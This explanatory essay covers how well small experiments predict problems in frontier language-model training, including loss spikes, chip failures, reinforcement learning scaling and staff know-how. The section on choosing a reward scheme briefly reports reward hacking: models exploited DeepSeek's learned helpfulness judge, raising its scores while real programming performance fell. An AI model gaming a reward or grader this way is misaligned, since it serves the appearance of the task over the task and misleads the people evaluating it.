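Loss normally falls fairly smoothly during training, but in large runs it sometimes jumps. Google saw about 20 such spikes while training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Each time, engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it. Meta's team dealt with similar problems in OPT-175B by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

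Sometimes the loss recovers from a spike by itself. According to *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the K2 team's previous model, the team went back to a saved copy only when a spike was wide and harmful. But in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), researchers training models on chemical data report that the loss stayed high after a spike. If nobody notices that the loss has stayed high, the run continues and wastes compute.

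The basic mechanism is that training takes steps that are too large for the shape of the loss. Picture the loss as a valley with the best settings along its floor. If the curvature of the valley is k and the learning rate is η, one step multiplies the distance from the floor by:

1 − η · k

When η · k is below 2, the distance shrinks. When it is above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the opposite side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, but the curvature at those points is w₁² + w₂², which varies from point to point.

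With a learning rate of 0.5, training is stable at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero, the curvature is 2 and η · k is 1. The loss is also zero at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, but the curvature there is 4.25 and η · k is 2.125, so any small error grows by 12.5% with each step and is about ten times as large after 20 steps. A researcher looking only at the loss couldn't tell the two points apart, so a run can look healthy until shortly before a spike.

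Adam can push a model over this limit even if the learning rate setting doesn't change. It raises the effective learning rate for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. If some parameters' gradients stay near zero, the running average of their squares shrinks by 0.1% a step at the usual setting, and after 1,000 steps their effective learning rate has risen by about 65%. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this pattern before each of seven spikes in a model with about 10 million parameters. A 187-million-parameter model also had spikes, which became less frequent when the researchers reduced the weight of old gradients in the average.

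Researchers can therefore study at least some kinds of spikes with very small models. An earlier study reproduced two other kinds of instability at small scale. Whether the spikes in the largest runs have the same causes is still an open problem, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

Small tests can also miss a spike that the full model would have. In the chemistry project, spikes never occurred in models with fewer than ten layers and seemed to become more likely as the researchers added layers. But the 10-million-parameter language model that had seven spikes has only eight layers, so the ten-layer limit isn't general. A team that tests with a shallow model has some reason to worry, but it has no rule for how many layers are enough.

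The length of the run matters too. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports on a 162-million-parameter model that had fast loss spikes early in training. Avoiding the text that set off the spikes left the model unstable, so the cause lay partly in the model's parameters or in the state of the update rule, which casts some doubt on skipping batches as a lasting cure. Letting the model learn a scaling factor in its normalisation layers prevented the fast spikes, but models with this fix could still develop a slower instability during long training. The fix would therefore have passed a short test even though it can fail later.

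A medium-sized run is good at finding frequent spikes. If spikes occur at random at a steady rate, averaging 20 over a final run, a test with a tenth of the steps would have two on average and a 14% chance of having none. The same test would have only about a 10% chance of catching a problem that occurs once in the whole run. A problem that needs a long build-up won't appear in a short test, whatever the size of the model. Running a smaller model for the full number of steps can reveal some of these problems, but not those that also depend on size. Instabilities that need both a large model and a long run are among the few faults that only a run near full scale can rule out.

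### Faults that appear only across thousands of chips

In most large runs, all the chips work in step, so a fault in one stops the whole job, and larger jobs stop more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives failure figures for several models. BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs and lost one or two a week. OPT-175B used 992 GPUs and was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. Meta's Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for pretraining and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days.

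According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 419 of the Llama 3 interruptions were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of these, and GPU memory faults were 17% of the total. Because Meta had automated most of the recovery, the job still spent more than 90% of its time training.

Meta has since published data on larger jobs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. They put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The table assumes eight GPUs per server, the usual number.

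| Job | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8 hours | about 8,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | about 3 hours | about 51,000 |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | about 83,000 |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | about 30,000 |

The projects count interruptions differently. BLOOM's figure covers only GPU failures, for example, while OPT's includes outside causes. Even so, the failure rate clearly depends on more than the number of GPUs. Extrapolating from Meta's 32,000-GPU job by GPU count would have predicted a failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report failures nearly three times as often and don't explain why.

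Recovery also slows down as the job grows. After a failure, the GPUs have to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, almost twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. The entire recovery could take up to 10 minutes at the larger size. With a failure every 18 minutes, recoveries that long would leave only 44% of the time for training, compared with 95% to 97% in the job on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues redesigned the system so that the rest of the job continues while the affected group of GPUs restarts, and report that this raised the training share to 80%.

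Chips that keep running but produce wrong results are harder to deal with. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta attributed 37 of 678 interruptions to such errors and traced them to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

Faults like these can look like the instabilities that Adam causes. A ByteDance system that monitored jobs on 9,600 GPUs for three months found 38,236 obvious failures and 5,948 silent ones. It detected the silent ones by checking for a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradients, so an engineer who sees a spike has to work out whether the training recipe or a faulty machine caused it.

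Small tests often miss a rare faulty server because they don't include it. With seven faulty servers out of about 4,000, a test on 100 servers picked at random would include at least one of the seven 16% of the time, and a test on 400 would do so about half the time. But after the large job had exposed the problem, Meta's engineers could look for it on a small scale. They ran the same training steps on individual servers, in a mode that should always give identical results, and looked for servers whose results differed.

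Software bugs cause less trouble at this scale. Researchers told Forethought that they don't lose much time to bugs in large experiments because small runs have already caught most of them. One of Owen's interviewees described looking for a fault by first training on a single machine, or without splitting the work, and then slowly scaling up and adding components until the failure returned. This works if the fault appears at a size the engineer can test. Owen lists the possibility that large scale matters as a weakness of a proposed debugging test for AI systems, and suggests no fix. The bug that OpenAI staff hunted during GPT-4.5's training was hard to find partly because it rarely appeared.

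Testing for faults across thousands of chips takes the full number of chips, but not the full amount of compute. A laboratory could train the full-size model on the whole cluster for three days of a planned 90-day run, using about 3% of the compute. With a failure every 18 minutes, it would see about 240 failures and could check whether recovery works. Silent errors would be harder to catch, because they interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job only about once every two days, and at that rate three days would produce only one or two. The test also requires owning or renting the whole cluster, so a smaller developer can't run it even with plenty of time.

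Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery times on 98,000 GPUs but used only 256 to check whether continuing training without some of the GPUs would harm the model, and extrapolated from the results. They found no significant effect on final quality, though progress during training became somewhat more uneven. They wanted to repeat the recovery measurements to filter out noise, but experiments at that scale used too many resources.

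## Does post-training change the answer?

Post-training starts from a pretrained model and, until recently, took little compute compared with pretraining. A post-training question can therefore need a very large model and still take little compute to answer, as long as someone has already pretrained the model.

### Many small updates to one large model

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, compared pretraining and post-training teams in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. Pretraining teams have to fit their improvements into a few big runs a year, while post-training teams can mostly add improvements continuously. He thinks this and the lower cost make post-training far more approachable for smaller developers, though still extremely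 hard.

His example is the institute's Tülu 3 project, which post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models between mid-July and late November 2024. He said the team did hundreds of experiments, and he gave a rough breakdown of them. The table assumes 500 runs, the smallest lasting a full day and the largest three days. His GPU figures are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers.

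| Model size (parameters) | Share of runs | Typical run | GPU-days per run | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | about 80% | 8 or 32 GPUs, under a day | 8 to 32 | 24–37% |
| 70 billion | about 19% | 32 or 64 GPUs, 2–3 days | 64 to 192 | 46–52% |
| 405 billion | a handful | 256 GPUs, several days | about 770 | 11–29% |

Even the largest of these experiments used far less compute than the pretraining it relied on. Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 took about 885,000 GPU-days, more than a thousand times as much as one 405-billion-parameter experiment. The whole Tülu 3 project used 100 to 600 GPUs at a time, which adds up to at most 9% of the pretraining compute. The institute could test its ideas on a model of nearly frontier size because Meta had released it for anyone to use.

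Lambert also said that post-training results transfer extremely well from small models to large ones, though the large models may need less data and a lower learning rate. He found it harder to move a recipe to a different base model (the pretrained model that post-training starts from). All the Tülu 3 models came from the same Llama family, which favoured transfer across sizes.

A developer can also add new kinds of post-training one after another, whereas changes to the architecture have to go in at the start of pretraining. A 2026 review of post-training recipes in Interconnects describes how GLM-5, a Chinese model, went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for acting as an agent, then for general use.

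### Did reasoning show up first in small models?

DeepSeek gave the most detailed public account of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without first imitating examples written by people. The training program rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

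DeepSeek had first tried the idea on smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts consistently failed to improve much on the AIME. As their answers got longer, they tended to repeat themselves and couldn't make use of the extra reasoning. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The team says that promising results on a 30-billion-parameter model, which had about a twentieth of the final model's parameters, gave it the confidence to scale up. A team that had stopped at 7 billion would have concluded that the method didn't work.

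Size alone doesn't explain the failures, because DeepSeek later got the method to work on another 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics, scored 22.3% on the AIME after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo, which reached 56.4% by reinforcement learning from its own base model. Success probably depends on how capable the base model already is, and a small model can become capable enough with sufficient suitable pretraining.

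DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained another copy on 800,000 samples produced with R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
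|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The gap isn't always this wide. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral on a 24-billion-parameter model, in which distillation won by only 60.71 to 58.91 on average. MiMo's 56.4% is slightly higher than the 55.5% of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, although the two started from different base models.

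Distillation is a good way to build a small model, but it needs a strong large model to generate the samples. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human abilities may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. A frontier lab has no better model to distill from, so distillation can't replace the lab's own large run.

### Predicting long runs from short ones

Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate than pretraining because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, instead of from a fixed set of text. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that the field still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling. They trained agents to play two video games and found that average reward was a poor quantity to extrapolate. When they rated the agents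 against one another with Elo scores, as in chess, the trend held over a hundredfold increase in compute. The agents were small networks, not language models, and the researchers argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

For language models, the largest open study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who worked mostly at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

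R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve has a ceiling because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and most methods level off well below that.

A short run can favour the wrong method if the two methods have different ceilings. In an invented example, both methods start at a pass rate of 20%, with B equal to 1. Method X has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 2,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 60% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

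| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| 8,000 | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| 16,000 | 46.7% | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 49.4% | 58.1% |

Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. Larger batches and longer answers both slowed training at first but led to higher ceilings. To address this, they estimate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, but small measurement errors there can change the estimate a lot. If a researcher measured method Y only at 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, and the second reading came out at 38.8% instead of 37.8%, the formula would give a ceiling of 73% instead of 60%. More measurements reduce the error, but a run that hasn't begun to level off contains little information about where it will.

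This may be why the study's successful forecasts extrapolate only a short way. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In pretraining, DeepSeek had extrapolated by a factor of a thousand.

Computing the model's final layer in higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% with an early version of the recipe. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again on the mixture of experts. A team that tested only the small model would have wrongly concluded that removing the higher precision was harmless.

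Results from small models can predict how larger ones will learn, over a modest range of sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to 63 models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. They fitted curves to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Bigger models learned more efficiently, though the gains faded beyond 32 billion parameters. The forecasts were for mathematics and reached only 2.25 times the largest size they fitted. Training on mathematics barely helped with code or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

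Even two models of similar size can respond differently to the same training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The accuracy of the fitted curves also depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. These results support Lambert's remark that changing base models is harder than changing size. A lab can't safely assume that a result on last year's base model will hold on this year's.

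Pretraining quality also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model did after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

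For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning, as opposed to pretraining, rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. If this holds for much larger language models, a lab that scales up will want to increase its reinforcement learning compute faster than its pretraining compute.

### How large the runs have become

DeepSeek put the final runs for R1-Zero and R1, including creating the data for supervised fine-tuning, at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The base model cost $5.58 million by the same kind of accounting. Khatri and colleagues say R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

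Increases like these were practical because reinforcement learning started from so little compute. If it uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase takes it to 37.5% and raises total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase takes it to 375% and multiplies total training compute by about 3.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning scaling is approaching its limits.

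Figures for 2026 are scarce. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in an analysts' newsletter, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that labs were focusing on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor has disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account from a marketing blog, but it fits the trend.

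A small model doesn't guarantee a small experiment either. Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model with only 8 billion parameters, but it used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's run, and on newer chips. Their larger mixture-of-experts model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If a laboratory already has a better base model, starting from it may therefore be the way to get a higher score with the least additional compute.

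### Choosing a reward scheme

A laboratory with a pretrained model has to decide how to reward it for good reasoning. A program could check only the final answer, or a second model could score the whole answer or each step. The laboratory could also add a reward for something users want, such as keeping the reasoning in one language. DeepSeek considered all of these options, so its report gives evidence on how each can be tested.

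The laboratory can check the grading program without training anything, by running it on a few thousand saved answers, having people mark the same answers, and counting the disagreements. If the program rejects correct answers written in an unusual format, the comparison will show this whether a small or a large model wrote them.

A small model can also show the effect of a secondary reward. DeepSeek tested its language reward, the share of reasoning words in the target language, on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at coding. The test took little compute, but it still depended on a large model because the small one had learned to reason by training on R1's answers.

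A laboratory needs a capable base model to test whether a reward for correct final answers is enough. As with training on people's preferences, a weak model may rarely produce a good answer to learn from. DeepSeek's method samples 16 answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, all 16 are wrong for 85% of questions. At 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting score on the AIME, all 16 are wrong for about 7%. DeepSeek said the problem with its early 7-billion-parameter model was repetition, not a lack of correct answers, but either could lead a team to reject a reward scheme that works on a better model. A trial at around 30 billion parameters was large enough for DeepSeek.

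Reward exploitation is the hardest thing to test for with little compute, because it can take a long run to appear. DeepSeek trained a second model to judge how helpful answers were. As training went on, the scores from this judge kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage. It also gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps, partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct, and partly because it found that models inevitably exploit a learned judge. A test of a few hundred training steps could make a flawed judge look excellent. Training a small model for longer would catch some of these flaws, but a more capable model might exploit others.

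The laboratory can settle the choice by training the full-size model with each of the remaining schemes. At DeepSeek's prices, four runs as long as R1-Zero's would have cost about $810,000, or a seventh of the cost of pretraining the base model. Comparing four pretraining recipes this way would mean paying for pretraining four times. But if a reinforcement learning run uses as much compute as pretraining, the post-training team, like a pretraining team, has to choose most of its recipe from smaller experiments.

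## How much know-how comes only from running frontier training?

A team that has chosen its training recipe still has to start the large run, keep it going for months, and decide what to do when something goes wrong. People who have done this rely partly on know-how they gained by doing the work and can't fully write down. If much of that know-how comes only from frontier runs, a company with plenty of chips but no experience of such runs would waste many of those chips.

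Laboratory staff describe five skills of this kind: recognising a failing run from its curves, knowing which odd readings to ignore, deciding whether to restart, coordinating large teams, and judging which small-scale results to trust. OpenAI gave the most detailed public account in April 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to three people who had worked on pretraining GPT-4.5. They were Amin Tootoonchian (chief system architect), Alex Paino (lead for pretraining machine learning), and Daniel Selsam (researcher). Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* consists of machine-made notes on the conversation, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* contains quotations from it with his comments. Both contain transcription errors and often leave out the speaker's name.

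### Two years on GPT-4.5

The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. In roughly a year of work before training started, the team made several very large de-risking runs and studied whether each new feature kept its benefit as the model grew. The machine-learning and systems staff began designing the model and the training system together six to nine months before the launch.

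OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team started the run with known problems. One member said that OpenAI almost always launches runs with many unresolved issues and tries to make progress on them along the way, and that the hard part is avoiding unreasonable delays. Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 implies about $3.2 million a day, so a month's delay would waste about $100 million of computing if the chips stood idle. The actual cost would be lower, because researchers could use the chips for experiments. The team has to guess whether it will fix each remaining problem faster before the launch or after it.

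Some of the team's earlier experience no longer applied. No single cluster was big enough, so OpenAI changed how the system kept track of the run's state and spread the run over several clusters, which it hadn't needed to do for GPT-4. Tootoonchian called the result "at the edge of what we could keep up with." A new generation of hardware also fails often at first, for reasons nobody has seen before. Failures become much less frequent once engineers understand the hardware, so a team that plans for the later failure rate will lose more time at the start than it expected.

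At one point the team's status tracker predicted that training would take two years. The forecast fell as engineers fixed problems during the run, and some of their changes helped more than expected. A team without experience of earlier runs might have given up on this run, or kept going with one that really was hopeless.

### Which alarms to ignore

Altman asked what the staff did once the run had started, and one of them said they spent a lot of time watching loss curves. They also tracked many other statistics for unexpected trends. The signals were noisy, and one speaker compared judging the run's health to "reading tea leaves."

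Altman also asked how often something looked really bad and turned out to be fine. The speaker replied that this happened about half the time, and that if it happened less often, the team wouldn't be looking closely enough. This makes sense if a missed problem wastes far more time than a false alarm. If an investigation takes one day of work and an undetected fault wastes twenty, a team should investigate any suspected fault with more than a 5% chance of being real, even though many will turn out to be harmless.

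Engineers learn to estimate that chance by seeing how earlier alarms turned out. Small runs give them some practice, but the normal amount of noise changes with scale. Random variation in the loss on each batch of text shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so if it is 0.3% in a small run, it is about 0.03% with batches 100 times larger. A 0.3% deviation that is ordinary in the small run would be a serious warning in the large one. Engineers can calculate this adjustment, but they probably learn many others by watching large runs.

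### The bug that got the fewest votes

During the GPT-4.5 run, the team had several open bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms. One was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. A speaker said such a crash is very easy to dismiss, but that the team kept looking for the cause as a matter of discipline.

OpenAI had built tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted data, machine-learning mistakes and timing errors in the code. The staff also voted on the likely causes, and the right one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library that many AI developers use. OpenAI mostly ran its own code for the heavy calculations and used PyTorch's versions in corner cases that mattered little for speed. Someone reading through the code noticed that the run was using a code path that most people never hit, and fixing one line removed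 all the outstanding bugs.

The story is better evidence for persistence than for experienced intuition, because people who had trained GPT-4 ranked the true cause last. A short test can miss such a crash, just as it can miss a rare loss spike. If a crash occurs on average once every thousand steps, a 200-step test has only an 18% chance of triggering it. A small model can also trigger the crash if it uses the same function on similar data, and it can run for many more steps with the same compute.

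Other developers can learn from this bug without having to find it themselves. Once the library is fixed, they don't need to know the bug existed, and those who read about it learn that one cause can produce several seemingly unrelated symptoms. Neither the fix nor the lesson helps much with the next bug, which will probably be somewhere else.

### When to start again

A team that finds a serious fault in a running model can repair it and continue, go back to a saved copy, or start again. To see what the choice depends on, suppose that the chips and the end date are fixed. Let t be the share of the run already finished, and d the share of the whole run's computing power that the fault will have wasted by the end if the team repairs it and continues. Then:

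useful compute after restarting = 1 − t

useful compute after continuing = 1 − d

Restarting is better only if t, the training time already spent, is smaller than d, the training time lost to the fault if the team continues. If the fault slowed learning by 20% until the repair and did no lasting damage, d is 0.2 × t, so the team should always continue. If the fault has damaged the model in a way that will waste 10% of the whole run, the team should restart during the first tenth of the run and continue after that. Going back to a copy saved before the fault began loses only the work done since that copy was saved.

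In its 2025 training playbook, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, described restarting the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After about one trillion of the planned 11 trillion or so tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. Chips that shared a layer had started from the same random numbers, so parts of the layer were copies of one another. The team fixed this and started again. It had used about 9% of the run, so by the rule above the restart was worthwhile if the damage would otherwise have wasted more than 9%.

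The time t is easy to read off, but d is a guess about how a damaged model will develop. Experienced staff can compare the fault with earlier ones. A team without that experience could deliberately put the same fault into a small model, repair it in one copy, restart another copy, and compare the two. This would take little compute, though the small model might recover more easily than the large one.

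### Is it a mistake or a limit?

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, thinks mistakes explain some of the scepticism about scaling. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that people often do something wrong the first time they scale up, then see that more compute doesn't lead to a better model. He said it is always hard to know whether you have made a mistake or reached a fundamental limit.

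The loss curve alone may not show whether a run has a fault or scaling has stopped working. In the invented baseline used earlier, the loss falls from 1.00 at the smallest size to 0.398 in a run 10,000 times larger. A fault that adds 0.02 to the loss at every size makes the smallest model 2% worse and the largest 5% worse. The curve flattens just as it would if the irreducible loss were 0.02 higher. Researchers who have seen a similar model do better will look for a fault, but others may conclude that scaling has stopped working.

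Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* gives an example of a fault that can look like a scaling limit. Suppose a computer adds 1 to a running total 10,000 times, and its number format can't represent 1,025. Once the total reaches 1,024, each further addition rounds back down, so the final answer is about a tenth of the correct value. With only 1,000 additions, the answer is correct. A training system that sums many small corrections could likewise work perfectly in a small test and lose most of the corrections in a large run.

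Another question in the notes is whether training runs fail in about five ways, which a laboratory can learn to handle, or whether new problems keep appearing. If there are only a few kinds of failure, a newcomer could get most of the know-how from a checklist. Hardware failures may have a general solution. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that keeping saved copies of the training state in the chips' own memory would let training continue on millions of chips. But Tootoonchian's description of multicluster training and new hardware suggests that each big increase in scale brings some faults that nobody has listed.

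A laboratory could use its own logs to estimate the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind. A standard statistical method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of faults. If a log contains 200 faults and 20 kinds appear only once, the chance is about 10%. No frontier laboratory seems to have published such a count.

Joseph's accounts suggest that much of this know-how is engineering. According to a machine-written summary of his 2025 Y Combinator interview, he considers infrastructure, such as distributed computing and the efficient use of hardware, often more critical than new machine-learning ideas. In 2024 he said that people and time limited Anthropic more than compute or data did. A simple project might take a day and a complicated one months. He thought adding people couldn't easily speed this up when each experiment depends on understanding the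 one before. If so, a newcomer can't gain that understanding simply by running more experiments at once.

### How many people does it take?

Joseph managed more than 40 people in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller. The other public figures are larger, but they count different things.

| Team | People | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | over 40 | the group training its language models |
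| Google, December 2025 | 150 to 200 | day-to-day work on Gemini pretraining, including data, infrastructure and evaluation |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | hundreds | "almost all of OpenAI's effort" |
| OpenAI, a repeat of GPT-4 | 5 to 10 | a staff member's estimate of the smallest team |

Coordination gets harder faster than headcount grows. Among 40 people there are 780 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and among 150 there are 11,175. Managers reduce this problem by dividing the work among specialists, who optimise their own areas better. But the team then becomes less able to attempt ambitious changes, and fewer people understand the whole system, a trade-off Joseph discussed in a 2025 interview with Y Combinator. According to TeamDay, Borgeaud thought it was more important at Google for everyone on the team to be able to make progress than for a few people to race ahead.

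Managers learn to coordinate a team of 200 people partly by working in one. Borgeaud had already worked on Google DeepMind's earlier language models Gopher and Chinchilla. A small laboratory can't easily provide this practice, though managers from other large engineering projects would bring some of the skill.

Paino gave the estimate of 5 to 10 people when Altman asked about retraining GPT-4. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports Paino's explanation that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre, with far fewer people by using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme. Business Insider applies the "hundreds" to the original GPT-4, while Deciphr's transcript applies it to GPT-4.5. In either case, OpenAI had turned much of its staff's knowledge into software that a few people could operate.

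Paino was thinking of OpenAI staff using OpenAI's code, data and clusters, so the estimate doesn't show that any ten engineers could do it. Selsam gave a second reason that repeating a model is easier, and this one does apply to outsiders: "Just finding out someone else did something — it becomes immensely easier." A team that knows a result is possible can assume a disappointing run contains a mistake and keep looking for that mistake, which settles the question that Joseph found so hard.

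### Logbooks, playbooks and courses

Some of this know-how is public. In 2022 Meta published the logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. They reported at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines over two months. They also explained how they chose where to restart after the loss diverged. When it diverged, the loss scale, a factor that keeps small numbers from rounding to zero, tended to collapse, and the values in the model's last layer tended to jump in size. The team therefore looked for a saved copy in which the loss scale was still healthy and after which those values shrank.

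This rule comes from watching a large run fail repeatedly, but a reader can apply it without that experience. It may be out of date, because newer number formats often don't need a loss scale. Lockwood compares the GPT-4.5 team's days of watching curves with the OPT on-call logs. The comparison suggests that the work had changed less in three years than the software had.

Hugging Face's playbook goes further, explaining how its team chose the architecture and data as well as how it ran the job. But SmolLM3 trained on 384 H100 chips, a cluster hundreds of times smaller than a frontier team's. The team's small tests had missed the fault that forced the restart because the earlier models fitted on single chips, so the tests never used the code that splits a layer between chips. A frontier team would still recognise this problem.

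Students can now learn some lessons that had to be discovered on very large machines, because universities and public laboratories teach them. For example, Argonne National Laboratory's course slides *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) cover what happens when 50,000 processes load PyTorch at once. Each load takes thousands of small file operations, so at 2,000 per process, the storage system receives 100 million requests before training begins. A faster storage system wouldn't solve the problem, so the slides recommend keeping most processes away from the shared storage altogether.

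The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code along with its models, so others can see choices that most companies keep secret. A developer that copied the institute's recipe for Olmo 3 could in principle skip the development work, which took more than four-fifths of the project's GPU-hours. It would have a similar model, but its staff wouldn't have learned what the institute learned from its failures.

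### Newcomers and people who change employers

DeepSeek is good evidence that a newcomer can run a large job well. The company, founded in 2023, reported that it never had to go back to a saved copy during the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 the following year. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the team behind the previous model had come back from overseas, so the company probably didn't get its skills by hiring from American laboratories. But by the usual formula, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of Grok 4's. It used 2,048 chips, and many of the faults that Meta and OpenAI describe become common only in much larger jobs.

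xAI did work at the largest scale. Musk founded it in 2023, and less than two years later it had trained Grok-3 in the largest known run of its time. Its founding team included researchers from OpenAI and Google, so the company was new but many of its staff weren't.

Anthropic began in a similar way. Joseph was one of a small group that left OpenAI with Dario and Daniela Amodei to found it in December 2020, and he said that many of the people who had made GPT-3 now worked at Anthropic. Companies still recruit experienced people for pretraining. Noqta, a vendor's blog, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in 2026, but it is a weak source.

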